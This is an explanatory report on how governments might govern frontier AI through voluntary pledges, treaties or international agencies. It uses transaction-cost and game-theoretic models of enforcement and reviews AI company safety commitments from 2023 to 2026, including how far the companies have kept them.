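# Choosing between voluntary AI safety commitments, treaties and international agencies

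## The three kinds of arrangement and the costs of each

Governments can make public pledges, sign a treaty or found an international agency to agree on limits, tests and safeguards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, six countries and ten companies had just signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is not legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, had opened an AI convention for signature in 2024, but it still lacked the ratifications to enter into force. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Some scholars and AI executives had for years wanted to go further and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.

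### Pledges, treaties, agencies and what lies between

Many forums, networks and partnerships fall between a one-off pledge and a full agency, and officials run them without a founding treaty. Abbott and Faude (2020) call these low-cost institutions in *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance*. Their number has grown fast since the 1990s, according to Abbott and Biersteker in *Informal Governance in World Politics*.

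| Form | What it is | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A public pledge by companies or states that no law obliges them to keep | The Paris Call (2026) |
| Informal body | A standing forum or network without a founding treaty | The network of national AI safety institutes, launched in 2024 |
| Treaty | A written agreement that binds states under international law once it is in force | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
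| International agency | A standing organisation that states found by treaty, with its own staff, budget and powers | The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 with Shanghai as its seat |

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) compares legal arrangements on three dimensions, taken from the lawyer Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal. Many lawyers would instead divide the arrangements in this table only into binding and non-binding. Obligation is whether a rule is legally binding. Precision is how exactly it defines the required conduct. Delegation is how far states leave its interpretation and application to a third party.

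A pledge is not legally binding but can be very precise. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 contains some sixty pages of detailed provisions, including some on human rights, but the thirty-five states that signed it declared in the text that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty. A treaty adds legal obligation but not necessarily delegation, and plenty of treaties leave each party to judge everyone's compliance for itself. An agency adds delegation to a treaty, so governments that want an agency must also accept the burdens of a treaty.

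### Six costs

An agreement imposes two kinds of cost on its parties. The first is the cost of doing what they promised. If a government agrees that its companies will hold back a new model until outsiders have tested it, the companies lose some months of sales. The second is transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing. The choice of form mostly affects the transaction costs, which this section divides into five types: creation, operation, checking and enforcement, change, and exit. Loss of sovereignty is a sixth cost, more political than transactional in the economist's sense, but governments weigh it in the same decision.

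Creation costs, meaning bargaining time, domestic approval and start-up money, are high for treaties. Negotiators needed eight years for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and more than three for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. SALT II, a Soviet-American limit on long-range nuclear weapons, took seven years and then failed to win ratification in the US Senate. The political scientist Charles Lipson, who collects these figures in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), points out that the need for domestic approval can be enough to put governments off. The United States and the European Community gave up on a special treaty on competition policy partly because Congress and the member states would have had to approve it. They settled for regular meetings and a better exchange of information.

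Operation cost covers yearly spending on meetings, staff and a secretariat, plus the time officials at home spend turning the agreement into instructions. A pledge that nobody follows up costs almost nothing to run, while an agency has to pay its staff. Informal deals can still be awkward to run, especially secret ones. After the Second World War, Western European governments agreed to help with an American embargo on exports to the Soviet bloc but insisted on keeping their help quiet. Congress, which either did not know about this help or did not believe in it, passed a law in 1951 to cut off aid to allies that failed to take part.

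Compliance is hard to check and enforce under every kind of arrangement. A court can award damages when a firm breaks a contract, but states have nothing comparable, which is why Lipson calls the term "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" in international affairs. A treaty can still make checking and enforcement somewhat easier. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, set out which responses to a violation were permissible, and the SALT agreements gave the United States and the Soviet Union a commission for consultation. An agency can go further and employ inspectors, so that members share the cost of inspections instead of each relying on its own intelligence service.

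Change cost is the difficulty of revising an arrangement's terms. It matters a great deal for AI, because a rule that suits this year's systems may not suit next year's. Many treaties contain clauses that permit renegotiation, but Lipson judges the process slow and nearly always impractical. Informal texts are much easier to amend. The oil exporters' cartel OPEC frames its production quotas informally, even though its members' economies depend on them, because the members want to be able to change the numbers quickly when the market moves.

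Exit cost is what a party loses by leaving an agreement, such as the benefits of membership, its reputation, or the other parties' restraint. In practice, any state can leave any agreement. Treaty drafters often include withdrawal terms anyway, because leaving lawfully damages a state's reputation less, and this encourages hesitant governments to join.

Sovereignty cost is the freedom of action a state gives up by accepting outside rules, inspection or judgment. It is lowest for a pledge and highest for an agency that can inspect or rule on disputes. With frontier AI, states are likely to object most to inspection, since an inspector who can confirm what a laboratory is training may also learn how the laboratory trains it.

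High exit and sovereignty costs help make a government's promise credible. If a government can drop a promise without consequence, other governments have little reason to change their own plans in response. The arrangement with the lowest total across the six costs is therefore not necessarily the best one.

### Why states pay to build institutions, and keep them

The standard explanation for why states build institutions despite their high costs comes from the American political scientist Robert Keohane. He gave it in a 1982 article and expanded it in his book *After Hegemony* (1984). *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2006) reprints the article in abridged form.

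Keohane begins with a result from the economist Ronald Coase: independent parties can reach an efficient deal without further help if the law settles who is liable for what, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining is free. World politics meets none of these conditions. There is no world government to assign liability, information about other states is hard or impossible to get, and bargaining costs are often very high. A regime, Keohane's word for a standing set of rules, norms, principles and procedures around some issue, is useful to the extent that it eases one of these problems. He does not expect regimes to help much with liability, but they can provide a ready-made place to negotiate and better information about what other states are doing.

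He also states when a regime is worth its set-up cost, and the condition is easy to put in symbols. Let a stand-alone deal cost *a*, let the same deal cost *b* inside a standing framework, and let the framework cost *F* to establish. With *n* deals to make, the framework pays when

n × a > F + n × b, that is, when n > F / (a − b).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate deal takes twelve months of diplomacy, while a framework takes thirty months to set up and each deal inside it takes four. Each deal inside the framework then saves eight months, so the framework saves time overall from the fourth deal onwards (30 / 8 is 3.75). Governments that expect to make only one or two agreements would do better to negotiate them separately.

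The case for an institution depends heavily on how many linked agreements lie ahead, which Keohane calls issue density. AI safety seems to have high issue density, because an agreement on testing before release soon raises questions about who may see the results, how to secure the models and what counts as an incident, and the answers will need revision as the systems change.

The same inequality helps explain why states keep institutions they might not found again. Once the framework exists, *F* is already spent, so members only need to consider whether *b* is still smaller than *a*. By then the framework also provides information that members would have to replace if they abandoned it. Keohane uses this to explain how a regime can outlast the conditions that produced it, including the dominance of the state that did most to create it.

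International arrangements can face three problems that bear on AI. First, a government has to organise them, and it must expect to gain more for itself than it spends, so arrangements that would benefit everyone can fail because no government will start them. Second, many links between issues can make a regime harder to create, as Keohane says happened in the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s. Third, the states keenest to join may be the least useful members. When the purpose is to share research and development information, weak states have much to gain and little to give, but the arrangement fails without the strong ones. A body for sharing AI safety research would face this problem directly, because companies in a few countries hold most of the knowledge.

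### Binding promises and flexible ones

Keohane's argument is about whether to build a framework at all. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal 2000, reprinted in Ku and Diehl's 2009 reader *International Law*) is about how legal the framework should be. It defines hard law as precise, binding obligations with a third party to interpret them, and soft law as weaker on one or more of those dimensions.

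Hard law makes promises more credible. A state that has signed a precise text has less room to argue later that it meant something else, especially if a tribunal decides what the text means. But hard law takes longer to negotiate, needs domestic approval and limits sovereignty more. Soft law is easier to agree on, intrudes less, and leaves room for revision when nobody yet knows how a problem will develop. Governments can also make an agreement hard in some respects and soft in others. Binding but vague duties let countries with very different domestic laws sign the same text, and a precise but non-binding code lets them try a rule before committing to it.

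Lipson reaches a similar trade-off by different reasoning. He concludes that a treaty's solemn language, which no court will enforce, is a signal. By signing and ratifying in public, a state stakes its reputation on keeping its word. Whether that is enough to keep it compliant depends on the immediate gain from breaking the agreement, the value of the future benefits it would lose, and the damage to its reputation.

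A toy calculation shows when the form of the agreement matters. Suppose cheating brings a one-off gain of 5, while keeping the agreement is worth 1 a year plus the value of a good reputation, which is 0.2 a year for a pledge and 1 a year for a treaty. If a party values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, the future stream is worth nine times the annual amount, or 10.8 for the pledge and 18 for the treaty. Both exceed the gain from cheating, so both agreements hold. At 80 per cent the multiple falls to four, and the pledge (4.8) fails while the treaty (8) survives. At 50 per cent the multiple is one and both fail. On these figures the treaty is worth the extra trouble only in the middle case. Lipson draws attention to the last case, because states use treaties to seal partnerships for war, when immediate concerns outweigh future ones.

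He finds four reasons why states nonetheless choose informal agreements: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to be able to renegotiate, or to reach agreement quickly. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the extreme case of hurry. Kennedy accepted the terms of Khrushchev's letter of 26 October the next day. The bargain also included the withdrawal of outdated American missiles from Turkey and Italy, which was too sensitive to write down. Informality also comes in degrees. A written declaration by heads of government commits a country more than an exchange of notes between agencies, so a leaders' statement at an AI summit and a memorandum between two testing institutes differ in how far they commit a country, even though neither is a treaty.

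Agreements that skip ratification are less reliable. A ratification debate is slow, but it shows other governments how deep the support for an agreement is, and it involves the legislators, officials and interest groups who will later defend it. The unratified SALT II treaty lasted for years as an informal understanding, even past the date on which it would have expired, but during that time President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating it.

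Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin, in a 2000 article that Simmons and Steinberg also include, question whether more law produces more cooperation. They point to GATT, a weakly legalised institution that still sustained widespread trade liberalisation. They argue that making the rules more legal changed how domestic interest groups mobilised, which may hinder further liberalisation. Shaffer and Pollack dispute the common assumption that soft rules either substitute for hard ones or lead to them. When powerful states disagree about who gains and who loses, they often promote new rules to undermine existing ones, as the United States and the European Union did in their dispute over genetically modified food. An AI pledge may therefore be a first step towards a treaty or a way to prevent one.

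Lipson's account of arms control is the best guide to how these considerations might combine for AI. Soviet and American negotiators nearly always aimed at full treaties. He thinks this was practical because weapons took years to build and surveillance could detect them in advance, so each side could predict what it would lose under the limits. AI developers release new models within months, which on his reasoning favours an agreement that is easier to revise. But the gains from secretly breaking a limit on frontier AI could be very large, and informal promises are weakest when the gains from cheating are large. The arms negotiators faced a milder version of this problem with new weapons, and they responded with a short binding treaty that had a fixed expiry date and covered only the weapons they knew about.

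## Working out what the arrangement has to enforce

How far a government can trust an informal promise depends on what the other side would gain by breaking it. A country gains nothing by abandoning a test format that everyone else uses, whereas secretly breaching a limit on AI training could give it a lasting lead. So before negotiators compare pledges, treaties and agencies, they need to know whether the parties only have to coordinate or would be tempted to break the agreement.

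### Coordination and defection

Game theorists study decisions whose results depend on what others choose, and they often show these decisions in two-by-two tables. The tables below use invented numbers. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

Suppose two national testing institutes must each pick one of two methods for measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack. They can compare results only if they pick the same one.

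| | B uses method 1 | B uses method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses method 1** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses method 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both countries use method 1, A would fall from 3 to 0 by switching alone, and B from 2 to 0, so neither switches. The same holds for method 2. This is a coordination game, and the agreement needs no inspectors because neither country gains by breaking it. The countries may still argue about which method to adopt, since each does better under a different one.

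Now suppose the two countries promise to keep the training of new models below some limit.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by breaking the limit whatever B does. If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B breaks it, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both break the limit and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists write T for the payoff from cheating while the other side cooperates (5 here), R for mutual cooperation (3) and P for mutual defection (1).

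The Stag Hunt lies between these games. Each side wants to cooperate if the other does, but a side that cooperates alone does badly, so mistrust can ruin a deal even when neither side wants to cheat. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models choose in such games, matches capability races to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the Stag Hunt, and standard-setting to coordination.

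Which game a pause in AI development resembles depends partly on how dangerous racing is. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two countries that each choose to pause or advance. Each country's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of what it would then have, minus its costs. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly unless one advances alone and takes it all. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoff is therefore 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, its payoff is 3.2 and the other's is 0.6.

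That is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if a lone advance carried a risk above 34 per cent, its payoff would be below 2.5, and neither country would want to break a pause that the other was keeping. Gan picked these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Still, the example suggests that convincing a rival government of the danger could reduce the need for inspections.

The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to classifying problems as either coordination or Prisoner's Dilemma. Almost any agreement could take many forms, and the parties rank them differently, so they must first bargain over the terms and then enforce what they chose. Governments that agreed in principle to a training limit would still have to settle how high to set it and how to count the chips each country already owns. Bargaining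 and enforcement problems are therefore usually both present, and their severity varies from task to task.

### Five safety tasks

Governments do not have to solve every problem at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they can cooperate in many largely independent ways besides limiting AI development. Five possible tasks differ widely in how much a party gains by cheating and how easily others would notice.

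| Task | Gain from breaking the promise | How visible a breach is |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | None once others have adopted them | Obvious |
| Sharing safety research | Small: a country uses others' findings and keeps its own | Low, since outsiders do not know what a laboratory left out |
| Alerting others to incidents | Moderate: silence avoids embarrassment, lawsuits and exposure of weaknesses | Low until somebody leaks |
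| Mandatory testing before release | Large: months of extra sales | High for public releases, low for models used only in-house |
| Limits on training or capability | Very large: a lead over every rival that complies | Low without inspection |

A country can harm itself by keeping a promise to share research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work may advance a rival's capabilities, leak sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm. Tests for chemical or biological weapons capabilities are especially hard to share because they involve national security information. Governments are therefore likely to limit what they share, so an arrangement for sharing research needs to define safe topics more than it needs to detect cheating.

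Incident alerts resemble warnings about disease outbreaks. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses pandemics to illustrate how hard it is for governments to communicate reliably about such sensitive matters. Everyone gains from an early warning, but most of the disadvantages fall on the country that gives it.

Mandatory testing and limits on training both cost companies money, but training runs, unlike releases, are not public. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a mutual slowdown would need verification to ensure that both sides kept to it.

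Negotiators can sometimes choose to restrict an act that is easy to observe. American and Soviet negotiators spent years on a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections the Soviet Union would accept. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out the tests that would have needed inspectors. Fearon calls it straightforwardly self-enforcing, because each side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere and could then do the same. The closest AI equivalent would be a rule on releasing models rather than training them. Like the 1963 treaty, it would leave a gap, because a company could still use an untested model internally.

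### When a bargain enforces itself

A Prisoner's Dilemma played only once ends in defection, but governments deal with each other year after year, and one that cheats can lose future cooperation. Suppose each country keeps the limit until it catches the other breaking it, and from then on breaks it too, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let d be the discount factor, the value a government puts on a payoff next round compared with the same payoff now, and let p be the chance per round that a country's cheating is caught by the other side.

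A country that cheats for one round gains T − R immediately. With probability p the other side catches it, and it then gets P instead of R in every later round. The present value of that loss is d(R − P) / (1 − d). If nobody catches it, the bargain continues as before. Keeping the promise therefore pays when

T − R ≤ p × d × (R − P) / (1 − d),

which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + p(R − P)).

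A country that considers cheating again next round faces the same sum, so the condition covers repeated cheating too. With R = 3 and P = 1, these are the lowest discount factors at which the bargain holds:

| | Certain detection (p = 1) | One chance in four (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| **T = 5** | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **T = 9, a larger prize for racing ahead** | 0.75 | 0.92 |

A government that values next year at 90 per cent of this year would keep the bargain in three of these four cases. It would break it in the fourth, where the prize is large and detection is poor, and limits on training are likely to be in that position. Such a government would keep the bargain only if the yearly chance of detection were at least 11 per cent when T is 5 and 33 per cent when T is 9.

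The formula also shows that the size of the temptation alone is a poor guide to how hard a commitment is to enforce. Suppose that hiding an incident has a payoff of 4 and a one-in-four chance of being discovered, while releasing an untested model has a payoff of 5 and everyone sees it. Incident reporting then requires a discount factor of at least 0.67 and pre-release testing only 0.50, even though the gain from skipping the test is larger.

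Uneven terms make a bargain more fragile. Suppose the parties agree on a limit that gives one side 4 a round and the other only 2. With T = 5 and certain detection, the favoured side needs a discount factor of at least 0.25 to keep the deal, but the other needs at least 0.75, and the deal lasts only as long as the less satisfied party keeps it. Fearon gets the same result from a model that represents the difficulty of monitoring as a delay before the other side can detect a breach and respond. If there were no delay, cheating would bring no gain.

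### A long future makes bargaining harder

By this formula, patient governments should find it easy to cooperate. Fearon argues that patience also gives them a reason to hold out for better terms. If both sides expect an agreement to last for decades, the difference between a good deal and a mediocre one adds up, and a patient government loses little by waiting.

He models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which two states prefer different versions of a deal and neither benefits until one gives in. In one of his examples, the better version is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and governments discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium (an equilibrium is an outcome in which neither state gains by changing its strategy alone), the average wait for a deal is one year. If the governments discount by 5 per cent instead, the average wait is two years, and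 the chance of a deal within the first year falls from 63 to 39 per cent.

Trade talks fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round of GATT, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let successive deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon reads the early Cold War arms race similarly. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its greater military potential for little in return. A government that believes its rival will run short of chips or money has the same reason to put off an AI agreement.

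Fearon allows only two possible deals in his main model. When negotiators can choose among many deals, the theory makes no clear prediction, and in some versions they settle at once. He claims that delay becomes more likely as the stakes extend further into the future, not that every long-term agreement will stall.

One solution is to use short-term agreements that the parties expect to renew. Each round of bargaining then settles less, so the parties have less reason to hold out for better terms, while the prospect of the next agreement still discourages cheating.

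Fearon's model also gives a reason to be careful about drawing lessons from the diplomatic record. Governments that expect cheating to ruin any deal have no reason to bargain seriously, so they may not negotiate or may sign something vague. The agreements that exist therefore come mostly from areas where enforcement looked manageable. If AI declarations are vague, it may be because their signatories doubted they could enforce anything more precise.

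### Matching the design to the problem

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, ask how states should design an institution for a given problem. They measure an enforcement problem by the lowest discount factor that would support cooperation, which the formula above gives. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to serve their own interests, and they offer sixteen conjectures about the designs that result. Eight case studies, on subjects from air travel to prisoners of war, tested most of the conjectures. Their concluding article, *Rational Design* (2001), reports the results. The table lists the conjectures on enforcement, uncertainty and the number of actors, and counts qualified support as support.

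| As this grows | States should choose | Findings in support |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation to cheat | Narrower membership | 0 of 3 |
| Temptation to cheat | More issues in one deal | 1 of 1 |
| Temptation to cheat | More tasks for a central body | 3 of 4 |
| Uncertainty about what others are doing | More tasks for a central body | 2 of 3 |
| Uncertainty about what others want | Narrower membership | 2 of 2 |
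| Uncertainty about the consequences of actions | More tasks for a central body | 2 of 3 |
| Uncertainty about the consequences of actions | More flexible terms | 5 of 5 |
| Uncertainty about the consequences of actions | More power for each member to block decisions | 2 of 2 |
| Number of parties | More tasks for a central body | 2 of 2 |
| Number of parties | Less control for each member | 0 of 1 |
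| Number of parties | Less flexible terms | 1 of 1 |

These are small numbers, and the case authors chose which conjectures to address, but the failure of the first conjecture is still instructive. Koremenos and colleagues expected states to deal with cheats by shutting them out. But a clean-water agreement without Germany achieves nothing if a German factory is polluting a river that flows into the Netherlands. A training limit that leaves out a country with a leading AI company has the same problem.

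A central body does not need the power to punish. The International Monetary Fund collects and publishes figures on its members' balance of payments, which saves each member from gathering them. The World Trade Organization rules on disputes but leaves retaliation to the injured party. For frontier AI, where governments are unsure what others are training, a body that only gathered and interpreted information could raise p without taking over enforcement.

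Combining issues in one deal raises R − P in the formula, because a cheat has more to lose. If a country that broke a training limit also lost trade worth 2 a round, R − P would rise from 2 to 4. With a large payoff from cheating (T = 9) and a one-in-four chance of detection, the discount factor needed would fall from 0.92 to 0.86. Doubling the chance of detection to one in two would have the same effect without linking issues. Linked deals also take longer to negotiate and can collapse together.

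Flexibility has the strongest support of any design feature, and it suits AI because nobody knows how dangerous the next generation of systems will be. It is also easier to achieve among few parties. Commodity agreements with forty or so members reopen their terms far less often than monetary agreements among the G7 economies. Two or three governments could therefore expect to regularly revise a limit on training, but members of a treaty open to the whole world would find that much harder.

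### Where the model strains

The theory of repeated bargains assumes that the parties care enough about the future to restrain what they do now. Koremenos and colleagues explicitly set aside crises, in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones. Frontier AI could come close to such a crisis, and it departs from the simple model in other ways too.

**Few players.** In a large group, even countries that a cheat did not harm can punish it. If only two countries matter, the victim has to do the punishing, mainly by resuming the race, which endangers the victim as well. In Gan's example, where a two-way race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, a country that discovers a breach gets a payoff of 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by staying paused, so the threat to resume is credible. If the risk were above about 53 per cent, the victim would do better to stay paused, and the rival could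 work this out in advance, so the threat would no longer be credible.

**Private firms.** An agreement between governments has to govern the companies that train the models. The OECD's anti-bribery convention, which had a similar problem, relies on national laws and courts to punish companies and uses a central inspection system to check that each state polices its own firms.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask instead whether two profit-seeking firms could restrain each other without any government. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can advance capability, and once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, pacing, meaning moving no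 faster than safety research allows, is stable and racing at full speed is not. In between, both are stable, and a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead.

For firms in that middle range, the problem looks more like coordination than policing. Both would do better by pacing together, but neither is confident that the other will. A public commitment could help, provided each firm can see what the other is doing. If firms see each other's models only after release, one can build a lead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that in part of the range, pacing survives only if the delay before firms see each other's models is short.

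**A prize that may be won once.** Fearon notes that in a civil war, a single betrayal by the faction that takes power can leave its opponents unable to retaliate. If a lead in frontier AI were decisive in the same way, a successful cheat would have no later rounds to fear, and deterrence would depend entirely on catching it in time. Let q be the chance of that. A cheat gets P if caught in time and T if not, so it complies only if qP + (1 − q)T is no more than R, or

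q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs used above, q must be at least 50 per cent when T is 5 and 75 per cent when T is 9. Greater patience no longer lowers these thresholds. In Gan's example the threshold is only 32 per cent, because a lone advance has a slightly higher payoff than a mutual pause. But a q of 32 per cent gives weak protection, since an attempt would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

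The time available for catching a cheat can also shrink during the agreement. Gan assumes that both sides keep adding computing power while they pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to overtake the leader. Two years later it would need less than 6, even though the visible gap is unchanged. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause it costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Rivals that are closer in strength have even less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and in Gan's example no pause would hold even at the start.

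For a race between two blocs, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning, and treating the one with the smallest increase as the most stable. Gan's results suggest that slowing the growth of computing power is one way to keep that increase small, since cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 when computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. A pause that also slowed the growth of each side's stock of chips should therefore leave more time to respond to a breach.

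## What voluntary commitments cost and what they deliver

Governments have so far tried to restrain frontier AI developers mainly through pledges, often obtained directly from the companies. A pledge is quick to make because no parliament has to approve it. Its effect depends on its depth, meaning how far it makes signers depart from what they would have done anyway, which is much harder to observe than whether they signed.

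### Making a pledge and making it stick

The host of a voluntary commitment is usually a government that wants a result soon. Its officials prepare a short text, invite companies or other governments to a meeting, and publish the list of signers. The Biden administration's 2023 commitments were three pages long, and the accord that President Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026 is one page. President Macron hosted the Paris Call meeting on 9 November 2026, and the final text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), went online that evening.

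Voluntary commitments take little to negotiate or run, so a signer's main burden is keeping the promise, for example by paying for tests, hiring auditors or delaying a release. A signer that quietly does none of this avoids that burden too.

Even so, governments sometimes refuse to sign. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, while American officials reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. A more concrete text might have satisfied Britain without persuading the United States.

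Trump called his 2026 accord "morally binding", but companies that ignore it face political, investor and reputational pressure and no legal penalty, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. Such pressure works only if outsiders can see the breach. They can easily tell when a company fails to publish test results it promised, but hardly anyone outside would know if it neglected its defences against insider theft.

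Other companies can apply pressure too, since a firm that spends money on testing has reason to complain about a rival that does not. Buyers have a stronger tool, because a bank or a ministry can require outside testing in its purchase contract, which courts can enforce. But a pledge alone gives buyers little reason to do so. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures are less likely to move markets and reorganise supply chains, so well-meaning companies may struggle to take steps that need coordination.

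### The main pledges from 2023 to 2026

| Pledge | Who joined | Main promise | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models, secure them, report on them publicly | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Open to any developer | Eleven actions on risk, security and transparency | Companies can answer a public questionnaire |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Withhold models whose risks they cannot mitigate | Each company publishes its own safety policy |
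| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Regular meetings and a planned committee |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 states and 10 companies in first reports | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | No deadlines or sanctions |

The eight White House commitments of 2023 included testing models for biological and cyber risks and protecting model weights, the learned parameters needed to run a model. The wording left large gaps. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it applied to no existing product. The September version instead covered models more powerful overall than the company's own best model.

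The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments.

The companies that signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that they promised to set thresholds at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate those risks. Keeping that promise could require a company to give up a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so two signers could release equally dangerous models and both claim to have complied. The signers also agreed to publish their safety policies by the Paris summit in February 2025. In March 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy.

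The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct in October 2023 through the Hiroshima process. Companies did not sign it as they had signed the White House text. Instead, since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has invited them to answer a common questionnaire about what they do under the code, and it publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare companies question by question, but the OECD does not check the answers.

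Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the reports. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

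Outside audits would improve on the 2023 text, which had no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company that picks its own auditor and agrees the standards with it will probably get a favorable report.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six signatory countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

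The promises vary in strength. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This excludes copies of a model that others have downloaded and run themselves. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. The signers recognise the value of better reporting arrangements for incident alerts and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but a company could do almost nothing about alerts without breaking its word.

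In one of the strongest passages, the signers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. A company in a country without such standards has nothing to comply with under this promise.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they do not object to pledges in general. Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call but not the accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Pledges require so little that each government can hold its own signing ceremony, and companies can choose which ones to sign.

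More voluntary commitments are planned. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20. Under the compact, outside experts would check how developers manage risks. If the United States and China sign it but it repeats the language of the Paris Call, it would improve coverage but not depth.

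### Scoring companies against their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. They broke the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' original wording. For each of the 16 signers, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point only where they found public evidence that the company had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

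The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13. Scores for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | All 16 companies |
| Watermark or trace AI-made audio and images | 92% on average, or 84% among the 8 companies with such models |
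| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 companies |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average, with 8 companies at zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average, with 11 companies at zero |
| Share information with government | 2 of 16 companies |

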